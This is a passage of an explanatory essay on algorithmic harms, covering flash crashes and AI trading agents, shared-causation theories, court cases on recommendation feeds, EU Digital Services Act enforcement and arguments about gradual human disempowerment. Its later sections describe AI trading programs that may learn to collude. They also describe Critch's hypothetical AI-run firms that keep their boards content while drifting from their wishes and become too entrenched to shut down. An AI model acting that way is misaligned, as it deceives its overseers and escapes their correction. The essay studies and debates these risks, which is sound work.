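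Even the cause of the recovery is uncertain. Many people credit the five-second pause. But Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund had been arriving later and later since the crash began. Soon after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds and the system began to label these reports as late. Prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they distrusted the data and returned when they could tell which prices were old, or the delay may just have resulted from frantic trading.

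Chilton concluded in 2010 that "there was no one culprit", which fits the evidence better than any of the accusations. Still, Waddell & Reed could have set a minimum price, which might well have prevented the crash. Sarao could also have obeyed the law, though that probably would not have prevented it.

### Pauses and price bands

In May 2010, while the investigation was still under way, the SEC's chairman announced that the agency was working with exchanges on pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too far. The new rule stopped trading in a share if its price changed by 10 per cent or more within five minutes, according to Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash*. The market already had pauses for a general fall in prices, but the drop on 6 May was not large enough to trigger them.

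A pause of this kind starts only after somebody has traded at a bad price, so from 2013 exchanges introduced price bands, which block such trades in advance. For most large companies, the band extends 5 per cent either side of the average price over the last five minutes. If a share has averaged 40 dollars, nobody can sell it for less than 38. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. Accenture's shares could not have fallen to one cent under this rule. Regulators also banned the placeholder offers.

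These measures interrupt the feedback loop no matter who started it. During a pause, a program that sells 9 per cent of recent volume cannot sell, stop orders cannot trigger one another, and slower investors have time to notice that shares are cheap.

The trading pauses introduced after the 2010 crash have drawbacks, which later crashes exposed. In *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure and the Flash Crash* (2012), Ananth Madhavan wrote that the reforms should help but that another crash with a different trigger remained possible. On the morning of 24 August 2015, after a fall in Chinese shares, American exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times. Many of the pauses affected exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves. Some funds fell by more than a quarter, although the shares they held had fallen far less. Because so many of those shares were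 paused or had not yet opened, arbitrageurs could not work out what the funds were worth and were reluctant to buy them. Exchanges later changed how they reopen trading after a pause.

In October 2016 the British pound fell by about 9 per cent against the dollar within minutes, during quiet trading hours in Asia. Most currency trading takes place directly between banks and other firms, so no single exchange could halt all of it. The Chicago exchange paused trading in its pound futures, but this may have made matters worse, because some firms relied on the futures price and stopped trading without it. A pause works best when it covers every market in which people trade the same asset.

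### AI traders that act alike or learn to coordinate

The trading programs of 2010 followed fairly simple rules. Regulators now worry about AI systems that choose their own trades, especially if many firms use similar ones. In a 2025 paper, the Bank of England warned that firms relying on the same models or data may act alike (PYMNTS, *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*). Canadian regulators raised the same concern that year (Lexpert, *Rising AI use may impact financial stability*). In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said that AI agents could amplify price swings by reacting in unison and might require new rules (Constantin, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). The Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined the risk again in November (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial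 AI*, 2026).

Similar behavior can be dangerous even if each firm trades no more than before. Suppose 20 funds each have a 5 per cent chance of selling 2,000 contracts in any given minute. If they decide independently, total sales average 2,000 contracts a minute and very rarely exceed 10,000. If they all use the same model and data, the average is still 2,000, but in one minute out of 20, on average, they all sell, for a total of 40,000 contracts, which is more than Waddell & Reed's program sold in the 13 minutes before the pause.

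Using different models would help only if they lead to different decisions. Firms with different software may still have to sell at the same moment if their risk limits are alike. A crash can also happen when traders follow different rules. In 2010 the mutual fund's program, the high-frequency traders and the arbitrageurs all did so, and the crash resulted from how their rules interacted.

Trading programs might also learn to coordinate, as some pricing programs do. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's committee, included collusion among the risks he described in November, as Jakubowski reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research by Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein that shows how well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to exploit investors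 who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. The speculators might, for example, buy early, wait for these investors to push the price higher, and then sell to them.

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, compared two kinds of AI in simulations. Q-learning programs, the type that learned to keep prices high in Calvano and colleagues' market, coordinated closely but were prone to something like a bank run, in which everyone withdraws because everyone else might. Language models were less prone to runs, but their behavior varied and was hard to predict. A regulator might therefore have to accept less predictable behavior to reduce the risk of runs.

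The evidence so far comes from models and simulations, along with warnings from officials, and none of it documents a real crash caused by AI agents acting alike. Trading pauses and price bands should still work against a sudden collapse, provided somebody is willing to buy when trading resumes. They would do little about coordination that keeps prices slightly wrong, because a share that drifts by 2 per cent never reaches the edge of a 5 per cent band.

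### Why a sudden crash is easier to repair than slow erosion

On 6 May 2010 everyone could see that the market had stopped working. Accenture shares traded at one cent three minutes after trading at about 40 dollars. The price was obviously wrong, and a computer could have recognised this without any information about the consulting business. Facebook had no comparable measure for party competition, because there is no reference value for how hostile Polish politics should have been in 2019. A change over several years also gives people time to get used to it and to find other explanations.

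Low prices also attract buyers. A trader who bought Accenture for a few dollars could expect a large profit within minutes, so self-interest helped push the price back up once people trusted the market again. But self-interest keeps political parties attacking each other once they have begun, because the first to stop loses attention to its rival. If Facebook had shut down for five seconds, or even five days, the parties would have had the same reasons to attack when it came back.

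## Who can be held responsible: courts, regulators and theories of shared causation

Exchanges could introduce trading pauses after the 2010 crash without settling who had caused it, but before a court awards compensation, someone must show that a particular company breached a legal duty and caused an injury. That is difficult when a platform, several parties and millions of users all contributed. American courts have mostly rejected claims that recommendation algorithms led to violence. In 2026, however, a young woman won damages from Meta and YouTube over designs that she said had addicted her as a child, and Meta settled similar claims by 47 states. The European Union requires the largest platforms to look for risks to society and reduce them, even if nobody can prove an injury.

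### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson introduced the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. Advisers, ministers and clerks all shape a government policy, so when it does harm, each can blame the others. Thompson rejected blaming only the person at the top, because that may punish a minister for a decision she never saw. He also rejected blaming the whole department equally, since the official who objected would be blamed as much as the one who pushed the policy through. He preferred to judge each official by what they contributed, what they knew and how free they were to act differently. He did not think an official escapes blame merely because someone else would have done the same.

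The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in 1996. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its programmers made errors, its manufacturer relied on software for safety checks that earlier models made with hardware, and hospital staff got used to its frequent error messages. Nissenbaum suggested making software companies strictly liable, so that they would pay for harm their products cause even if nobody can show carelessness. Victims would not have to identify a careless person inside the company, but they would still have to prove that the product caused the harm.

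### Five parties and one ranking rule

That proof can fail. Suppose a country's public debate turns hostile if its main platform uses a ranking rule that rewards attacks and at least three of the country's five political parties attack. The platform uses the rule, and all five parties attack.

Under the but-for test, an actor is a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. If party A had stayed polite, four parties would still have attacked and the debate would still have turned hostile. The same is true of each of the others, so no party is a but-for cause. The platform is one, because the harm would not have happened if it had not used the rule. The test therefore attributes the whole harm to the platform and none to the parties, even though the parties wrote every insult. Oddly, it clears the parties partly because so many of them attacked. If only three had attacked,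 each would have been a but-for cause.

Courts faced this problem long before platforms existed. In the textbook case, two careless people each start a fire, and the fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. American courts make an exception to the but-for test here and treat both fires as causes. In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright defended a more general rule, under which a contribution is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. The ranking rule and attacks by A, B and C would have been sufficient together, but not without A, so A's attack is a cause. The same reasoning applies to every party, so all six actors are causes, though a party that never attacked would not be.

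### Dividing the harm into shares

Wright's rule identifies the contributors but does not divide the harm among them. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, can be used for this. The calculation covers every order in which the six actors could arrive one at a time. In each order, the harm occurs as soon as the platform and three parties are present, and the actor that completes this set is assigned the whole harm. An actor's share is the fraction of all possible orders in which it completes the set.

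The platform does so if at least three parties have arrived before it, which means that it comes fourth, fifth or sixth. Each position is equally likely, so its share is 3/6, or 1/2. Party A completes the set only if the platform and exactly two other parties are already there. A must therefore come fourth, which has a probability of 1/6, and the platform must be one of the three actors before it, which has a probability of 3/5. A's share is 1/6 × 3/5 = 1/10, and so is every other party's. The general formula gives the same result:

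Share of actor *i* = sum over all groups *S* without *i* of [*s*! (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of actors, *s* is the size of the group, and *v* is 1 if the group is enough to cause the harm and 0 if it is not. For party A, the second bracket is 1 for only six groups, each made up of the platform and two of the other four parties. Each group has a weight of 3! × 2!/6! = 1/60, so the six weights add up to 1/10.

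Shapley proved that only this method meets a short list of conditions, including that the shares add up to the whole, that actors in the same position get equal shares, and that an actor who never makes a difference gets nothing. These conditions are reasonable, but there are other reasonable methods, such as the Banzhaf index, which counts groups instead of orders of arrival. The platform makes the difference between harm and no harm in 16 groups, and each party does so in 6, so the platform's share is about 35 per cent and each party's is about 13 per cent.

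The shares also depend on how many attacking parties it takes to turn the debate hostile, which nobody knows in a real country.

| Attacking parties needed | Platform's share | Each party's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/6 | 1/30 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The shares also depend on who is counted as a separate actor. If two managers at the platform each had to approve the rule, and the calculation counts them separately, their combined share is 5/7, or about 71 per cent, when three attacking parties are needed. Each attacking party's share falls to about 6 per cent, although no one has behaved differently.

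The economists Samuel Ferey and Pierre Dehez proposed in 2016 that courts could use the Shapley value to divide damages between several wrongdoers. An advantage of this convention is that everyone can check the arithmetic. It cannot establish guilt, because the calculation leaves out who knew of the danger, who was careless and who had a right to act. A party that truthfully accused a minister of corruption would get the same share as one that invented its accusations, if their contributions to the harm were equal.

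### Can a harm have nobody mainly responsible?

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort society-wide harms from AI by who is accountable for them. They first ask whether a unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If not, they call this "diffusion of responsibility", and they give the 2010 crash as an example. In one of their invented stories, scientists release a program that predicts, among other things, whether a person is likely to be arrested. Employers use it to screen applicants. Some rejected applicants turn to theft, and the police use the same program to decide whom to investigate, so the arrests make its predictions look accurate.

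One could blame the scientists, who chose to release the program, and each employer, who chose to ask it about arrests. Someone who takes "diffusion of responsibility" to mean that no one is responsible would excuse them all.

In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) accept that developers do not fully control what a machine-learning system does, but argue that this shifts no moral responsibility from people to the program. They compare developers to an employer who hires carelessly and is liable when the employee harms someone, even though the employer did not control the employee's every move. Similarly, a platform may be unable to predict which posts its ranking will promote, but it chose the objective and can change it when it learns of the effects.

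Some critics think it is a mistake to call a program an agent, because the word obscures the role of the people who built it. Chan and colleagues share this concern but defend the word, because people who assume that a program can never act on its own may not notice when they hand control to it.

The two papers are easier to reconcile than their main claims suggest, because Critch and Russell have a separate category, "willful indifference", for creators who knowingly allow harm as a side effect of seeking profit or influence. Their examples include misinformation. Facebook designed its ranking alone, so its case does not count as diffusion in their scheme. When Facebook changed the ranking in January 2018, it apparently hoped to bring people together, so at that point the change would have been what they call "worse than expected". After Facebook heard the parties' complaints in 2019, willful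 indifference plausibly describes its decision to leave parts of the change in place, unless its managers sincerely doubted the harm. The German petrol stations fit diffusion much better, since their owners bought software separately and may never have learned how it affected competition.

Chan and colleagues also say that a developer is probably at least partly to blame when a system causes harm, but that economic incentives and company culture matter as well. A society can make one company pay and also change the rules for all its competitors. Critch and Russell compare changing the rules to regulating food safety. Small amounts of lead in food can damage people's mental health over the years, although no single meal has a noticeable effect. Regulators limit lead in all food without having to trace anyone's illness to a particular meal.

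### Recommendation algorithms in American courts

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents American courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. A person libelled in a letter can sue the newspaper that printed it, but usually not a website that displayed it. Congress wrote this rule before platforms ranked posts for each user, and judges disagree about whether it covers that ranking.

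In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim arising from an Islamic State attack that killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. One victim's relatives argued that Twitter, Facebook and Google had helped the group by hosting its posts and recommending them to likely sympathisers. The court reasoned that the algorithms matched Islamic State videos to interested users just as they matched any other content. It also found that the relatives had not linked the companies closely enough to the attack, and that their theory would have made the companies liable for every attack by the group anywhere. However, the law at issue applies only to those who knowingly give terrorists substantial help, so the decision does not settle whether a platform can be liable for negligence.

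In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled that Section 230 did not protect TikTok from claims over a video its feed had recommended to ten-year-old Nylah Anderson. The video showed the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out, and she died after attempting it. The judges reasoned that Section 230 protects a company only from claims over the speech of others, and that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech. They relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided a few weeks earlier, in which the Supreme Court had said that platforms engage in expression of their own when they select and arrange other people's posts. The judges suggested that the result might have been different if she had searched for the video. The ruling allowed her mother's lawsuit to continue but did not find TikTok liable.

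An appeals court in Richmond, Virginia, came to nearly the opposite conclusion in February 2025. The plaintiff in *M.P. v. Meta* was the daughter of one of the nine people a white supremacist murdered in a Charleston church in 2015. She argued that Facebook's ranking had helped to radicalise the murderer. The court held that Section 230 protected the ranking of posts, which it compared to a newspaper editor's choice of where to place an article. It also found that she had alleged too few facts to connect Facebook's conduct with the murders, so her case would have had trouble even without Section 230.

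Families of people murdered in a racist attack at a Buffalo supermarket in 2022 sued several platforms on a similar theory. A trial judge let the suits proceed, but a New York appeals court dismissed them 3–2 in July 2025. The majority relied on Section 230 and added that if the recommendations were the platforms' own speech, the First Amendment would protect them instead. The two dissenting judges thought the families were complaining about a dangerously addictive product, which neither law was meant to protect. The Supreme Court has not settled the matter, since in *Moody* it left open whether using an algorithm that responds only to users' behavior counts as expression.

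### The addictive-design trials of 2026

Lawyers for young users argued that the platforms were dangerous products and sued over how they work. In November 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in California who oversees many of these suits, ruled that Section 230 still blocked claims over the use of algorithms to promote addictive engagement. She let other claims go ahead, such as those about poor parental controls.

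On 25 March 2026, a state jury in Los Angeles found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young user. Campaigners celebrated this verdict and one in New Mexico the day before (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). A judge refused to overturn the $6 million Los Angeles verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). In July Meta appealed, challenging the jury's finding that it had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (AP, 2026). YouTube appealed a few days later (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*). The appeals judges may therefore have to decide how far Section 230 protects such platform designs.

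A much larger case settled before a verdict. In August 2026 a federal trial began in Oakland over a lawsuit that 29 states had filed in 2023. In the trial's second week, with Mark Zuckerberg still to testify, Meta agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and some territories up to 17.1 billion dollars, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). The maximum is about 8.5 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue. Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day, as Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reported.

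Under the settlement described in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026), Meta will limit how long children can use Facebook and Instagram each day, stop sending them push notifications during school hours, check ages more reliably and restrict features such as "like" counts. Some of these changes are close to what Gonzalez Rogers ruled out for personal-injury claims in 2023, which is possible because a company can agree to more in a settlement than a court could order.

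The states accused Meta of hiding the harm from the public and of collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. A state bringing a deception claim has to prove that the company misled people, which it can do with the company's own documents. It does not have to show that Instagram caused any particular child's depression. This makes the problem of many hands much easier, because only one company made the misleading statements.

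The settlement also addresses competition by linking Meta's reforms to similar action by TikTok and YouTube, according to AP's report (2026). If only one platform limits teenagers' time, it may lose them to a competitor, just as the sober newspaper lost readers to the provocative one. The link could help all three companies change together, though it may also give Meta an excuse not to change if the others refuse.

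### Injury to one person and damage to public debate

The Los Angeles verdict concerned one person with a medical history and a record of what she did online. A claim like hers is still hard to prove, because family trouble or bullying can also cause depression. American civil courts usually ask whether the plaintiff's account is more likely than not. Suppose 10 in 1,000 teenagers develop a disorder when a platform lacks a certain feature, and 25 in 1,000 do when it has the feature. The feature then accounts for 15 of the 25 cases, so the chance that it caused any given case is 60 per cent. If the feature raises the number only from 10 to 15, the chance is 33 per cent. All 15 teenagers could then lose in court, although the feature made five of them ill. Evidence about an individual plaintiff, such as messages she sent at three in the morning, can improve her chances.

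A voter has no comparable evidence. The new rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees on average, and detecting this took thousands of participants. If one voter's gap was 40 degrees, nobody could prove that 1.5 of them came from Facebook. She would also have trouble getting into federal court, because American law requires that the person who sues has been injured and generally does not accept a grievance that every citizen shares.

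Harm to public debate presents other difficulties. Doctors broadly agree on what depression is, but there is no agreed measure of healthy debate, and some people will see a nastier campaign as more honest. The harm also depends on politicians and journalists, who decide for themselves what to publish. Much of what they publish is political speech, which the First Amendment protects most strongly. And if the ranking has changed what every party posts, there is no unaffected group for comparison.

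Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) reviewed 172 articles and other documents for *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, which treats harm between people and harm to society as separate categories. They emphasise that algorithmic harms arise when a technical system interacts with social conditions, and that technical fixes alone cannot remedy them. If they are right, a court will rarely find that a program alone caused a harm to society.

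An injury to one person is therefore easier to prove, but it isn't necessarily the greater harm. A small effect on each of 200 million voters could matter more than a severe effect on a few thousand children, or it could matter hardly at all. Lawsuits will mostly lead companies to focus on the harm to children. A deception claim over harm to public debate might succeed if a company had told its users that a ranking reduced hostility while its own data showed the reverse, but someone would first have to obtain the data.

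### The European duty to look for risks

The European Union's Digital Services Act, or DSA, does not wait for an injured person to sue. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of the population. Under Article 34, these companies must identify and assess systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of their services. The article names four kinds:

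- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy and free expression
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects on public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being, as well as gender-based violence

The Act covers "actual or foreseeable" effects on civic discourse, so a regulator does not have to prove that damage has happened or meet the but-for test. The company must consider how its recommendation algorithm influences each risk. It must also consider manipulation by others, so it cannot leave out a risk just because parties or fake accounts contribute to it.

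Article 35 then requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it has found. The measures listed include testing and adapting the recommendation algorithm. The regional experiment that would reveal a ranking's system-wide effect might qualify, though the article does not specifically require one.

Companies must assess these risks at least once a year and before introducing anything likely to have a critical impact on them. If the DSA had applied in 2018, Facebook would probably have had to assess its new ranking before launch. In the following year's assessment, it could hardly have ignored what European parties had told its researchers. But the company could still have concluded that the benefits justified the ranking, and the regulator would have had to show that this conclusion was unreasonable.

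That regulator is the European Commission, which alone can enforce these duties. It can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, as Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* explains. For Meta, 6 per cent of its 2025 revenue would be about 12 billion dollars. People who suffer damage from a breach may also seek compensation, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2024), but they would face much the same problems of proof as the American plaintiffs.

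### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission usually opens formal proceedings, investigates and then publishes preliminary findings, to which the company can respond. The case may end with a fine or with binding commitments to change. The table lists the main cases and their status in early December 2026.

| Platform | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| X | Misleading verification badges, incomplete advertising records, obstacles for researchers | Fined 120 million euros in December 2025; Commission accepted X's remedies in July 2026 |
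| Temu | A risk assessment based on general information about online shopping | Fined 200 million euros in 2026 |
| AliExpress | Failure to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products | Fined 550 million euros in July 2026 |
| Facebook and Instagram | Children under 13; addictive design; scam advertisements | Preliminary findings in 2026 |
| TikTok | Addictive design; feeds that lead users into "rabbit holes" | Preliminary findings in 2026 |
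| TikTok | Romania's presidential election of 2024 | Under investigation since December 2024 |
| X | Sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok | Under investigation |

According to Stan (2026, *AliExpress fine*), the AliExpress fine was the largest under the Digital Services Act at the time. Fines so far have concerned shopping, transparency and access to data, and the preliminary findings have mainly concerned children, mental health and fraud. None of these fines or findings is based on damage to civic discourse.

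The finding about TikTok comes close to covering harm to social institutions. In November the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* explained that the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The same would be true of videos about political enemies as of videos about sadness or body image. But the Commission named only harm to users' mental health, for which it can draw on medical research and on children's particular need for protection.

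Romania is the clearest test of the duty towards elections. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate, unexpectedly won the first round of the presidential election after campaigning on TikTok. Romanian authorities reported large disinformation campaigns and the use of bots, and the constitutional court annulled the vote. Campaigners, paid influencers, fake accounts and TikTok's algorithm may all have contributed to the result, and the European Commission began to investigate whether TikTok had properly handled its part of the risk. Romanians elected a president in a repeat election in May 2025, but the investigation was still open in October 2026, when the Commission was asking for more evidence (DailyBusiness.ro, *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România*, 2026).

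The Commission is also investigating how Meta handles political content. When it opened proceedings in April 2024, it questioned whether Meta's demotion of political posts complied with the DSA, and whether the company could close CrowdTangle without an adequate replacement for monitoring elections. So a platform can be investigated for showing too little political content as well as for rewarding the angriest posts.

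### Audits and the main criticisms

Platforms assess their own risks, and an independent auditor must check every year whether they have met their duties. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, but the DSA includes safeguards such as a ban on fees that depend on the result and a limit of ten consecutive years for one auditor. If the audit opinion is not fully positive, the platform must explain within a month how it will respond. These audits are harder than auditing a balance sheet, for which accountants have detailed standards. An auditor who reads that a platform's effect on civic discourse is "low" has no accepted scale for checking that rating, and may only be able to confirm that the company followed a sensible procedure.

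The Grok case exposed a more basic weakness in risk reporting under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). In late 2025 and early 2026, X's users could ask Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, points out that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed the chatbot, although it was built into the platform. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle wants the European Commission to specify which connected services a company must include in its reports. She also asks what the DSA can achieve against disputed harms such as disinformation if it fails against plainly illegal content.

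The campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate is more hopeful. In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, its staff member Sarah K (2026) notes that the Commission called one of Meta's assessments "incomplete and arbitrary" because it neglected outside evidence about how many children use its services. The Commission also faulted Temu for not examining whether its own recommendation system promoted illegal products. These cases suggest that a company can no longer satisfy the Commission with general statements. But both concerned things an outsider can count, and it is harder to imagine what an outsider could count to expose a careless assessment of civic discourse.

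Others object that the duty reaches too far. The Act does not define civic discourse, and much of what might damage it is legal. A cautious platform could protect itself by demoting all controversial political content, including accurate reporting and complaints from people with little power. A government could also press regulators to treat its critics as a risk. Vergnolle notes that the American administration has put heavy pressure on the EU to enforce the Act less strictly. This pressure may influence which cases the Commission pursues.

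The DSA also has difficulty with harm that several platforms cause together, because each company assesses only its own service. As in Manheim's model of accidental steering, three platforms could each honestly report that their own contribution was too small to turn public debate hostile, even though their combined effect did. Article 35 partly addresses this by requiring a board of national regulators, together with the Commission, to publish a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent risks across all the large platforms. The board could use this report to add up the platforms' contributions if the companies measured them in comparable ways.

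## The argument that institutions could slip out of human control step by step

People could still intervene when algorithms ran feeds, set prices and traded shares. Regulators fined platforms, exchanges paused trading, and a petrol station owner could go back to setting prices by hand. Some researchers argue that people could gradually lose this ability as companies and governments hand over one decision after another to AI, because those that refused would fall behind. This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI system rebelling. The argument relies heavily on hypothetical scenarios and historical comparisons, so each step needs to be tested separately.

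### The Production Web

The best-known version is a story Andrew Critch tells in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Software companies turn a new AI method into a "management assistant" that studies a firm's cash flows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can also direct their staff. Firms that use it heavily close deals faster, so the rest have to follow. Highly automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade with each other, until as a group they can operate without any outside input. Within a few years, most of them have replaced all their human workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

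People do well for a long time. Goods are cheap and plentiful, which makes it hard to win a case against the firms, because competition cases depend mainly on showing harm to consumers. The firms stop using banks because banks are too slow, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Even the boards can't tell whether the firms are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the firms are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. They use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen until people can no longer survive.

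Critch then rewrites the story several times.

| Version | What happens differently |
|---|---|
| Management first | Firms automate managers, then engineers, and replace banks with digital currencies |
| Engineering first | Firms automate engineers, then managers |
| Banks adapt | Banks automate themselves and keep the firms as customers; governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance |
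| Fast version | Self-running organisations spread within months, give away houses and run news sites that present them favourably |

In every version, competition rewards whoever removes a slow human step, regardless of which step goes first. Critch therefore calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, and thinks that aligning or shutting down one company or AI system would not be enough unless competitive pressure on all of them also eased.

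The versions illustrate this claim but are not evidence for it, because Critch chose how each one ends. He could have written another in which the largest economies agree on strict audits and refuse to trade with firms that evade them.

### Would aligned firms abandon their owners?

AI researchers often call a system aligned if it does what its owner wants. In response to Critch's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that the firms in the story are plainly not aligned. Competition may force a firm to automate and invest efficiently, but it does not determine how the firm uses the proceeds. A firm run by aligned AI would automate as fast as any other, then use its wealth for its shareholders, who need food and air like everyone else. The AI acting as chief executive would also warn the board if the company were heading for disaster. Christiano therefore sees the story as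 an ordinary failure of alignment and thinks the best remedy is to make AI systems do what their owners want.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that boards would knowingly give some of it up. At first the program consults the board regularly, but the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the program to ask less often. The program warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board accepts this because its competitors are doing the same. Every board would prefer that all of them slow down, but they fail to agree. Christiano answered that a program that keeps its board happy while drifting from what the board really wants is a central example of misalignment.

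This dispute is partly about a word and partly about how much it costs a firm to keep serving people, which Christiano thinks is very little. Suppose the average firm reinvests 99 per cent of its income, while another reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on people. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, then by the time the average firm has grown 10,000-fold, the second has grown 10,000^(95/99), or about 6,900-fold, and still has about 69 per cent of its original share of the economy. Christiano's own rougher estimate was about half.

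This calculation covers money, but the boards in Critch's reply give up their meetings to save time. A firm that needs a week to approve a deal may lose it to a rival that can close it in a minute. Critch also expects small advantages to add up, as when one country's companies pay slightly less attention to human values and grow slightly faster, and a rival country eventually copies them. Much of the disagreement depends on how large a disadvantage human oversight would be, which nobody knows.

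Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, doubted that governments would leave the boards alone. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over 40 trillion dollars a year and China over 14 trillion, out of a world total of more than 130 trillion. He argued that these governments already regulate companies for much weaker reasons than human extinction, and that honest AI advisers would warn them of the danger. Critch was less confident. In his personal judgement, there was at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control this century until humanity died out, compared with at most about 3 per cent for a takeover by a single power.

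Algorithms may also do harm while working as intended. The pricing programs at German petrol stations apparently served the owners well, and drivers paid more. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system can follow its specification perfectly and still make things worse once others adapt to it. In the paper's invented example, competing booking programs reserve restaurant tables that nobody will use, the restaurants respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people cannot get a meal although tables are empty. The paper also treats polarization by recommendation algorithms as established, although the experiments on real feeds do not support that much confidence.

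Such failures can leave the programs' owners in charge, so aligned AI might lead to a world in which a few owners keep control and everyone else loses it. That would be a serious harm, but in the Production Web the owners lose control too.

### The four premises of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from companies to culture and the state. They make six claims, which come down to four premises and a conclusion:

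1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and partly because they need human work and cooperation.
2. AI can replace people in almost all the roles that create this need.
3. Companies, governments and individuals each have their own reasons to make the replacement, and those who resist eventually lose out to those who don't.
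4. Economy, culture and state influence one another, so a loss of human influence over one can weaken it in the others.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events. In the milder form, which they call relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably but matter less and less. Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers receive 60 per cent of it, roughly their share in America for over a century. If AI makes the economy five times as large but the workers' share falls to 20 per cent, total wages rise from 60 to 100. Workers can buy more, but four fifths of all income goes elsewhere. In the extreme form, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to secure food or basic freedoms.

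Some historical evidence supports the first premise. States that live on oil revenue tend to be less accountable than states that have to tax their citizens. Governments that needed soldiers and educated workers often expanded schooling and political rights. But being needed protects people only if they can withhold what others need. Enslaved people were treated appallingly even though slave economies depended on them. A state can also remain accountable without needing taxes, as Norway did after it found oil, though Norway was already a democracy. Pensioners still have votes and incomes even though they do little paid work, but they are a weak test because they live among workers who expect to grow old themselves.

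The second premise is a forecast. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete for those other tasks too. In a simplified model they present, wages rise while automation is partial and collapse before it is complete, so high wages today are little evidence for or against the forecast. The premise must also hold for soldiers, police officers and officials, whose ability to refuse orders limits what a government can do.

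The third premise has more direct evidence. Parties and publishers adapted to Facebook's ranking even though many disliked it, and German petrol stations reportedly let their pricing software run with little intervention. The training in *Moloch's Bargain* also made models' sales pitches slightly more misleading. Kulveit and colleagues add that minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes apply to human workers but not to AI. People may also stop training for work that they expect a machine to do soon. But the pressure is strong where customers compare prices in seconds and weaker in a family court, which has no competitor to take its cases. Military rivalry could push a state to automate its air defences without giving it a reason to automate its courts.

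Kulveit and colleagues support the fourth premise with the example of the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to influence laws and public attitudes. They describe the links between economy, culture and state as "agnostic to human values". If so, the same links can help people, as when voters demand a law that restrains an industry. The premise therefore depends on the further claim that AI weakens people's position in all three systems at once.

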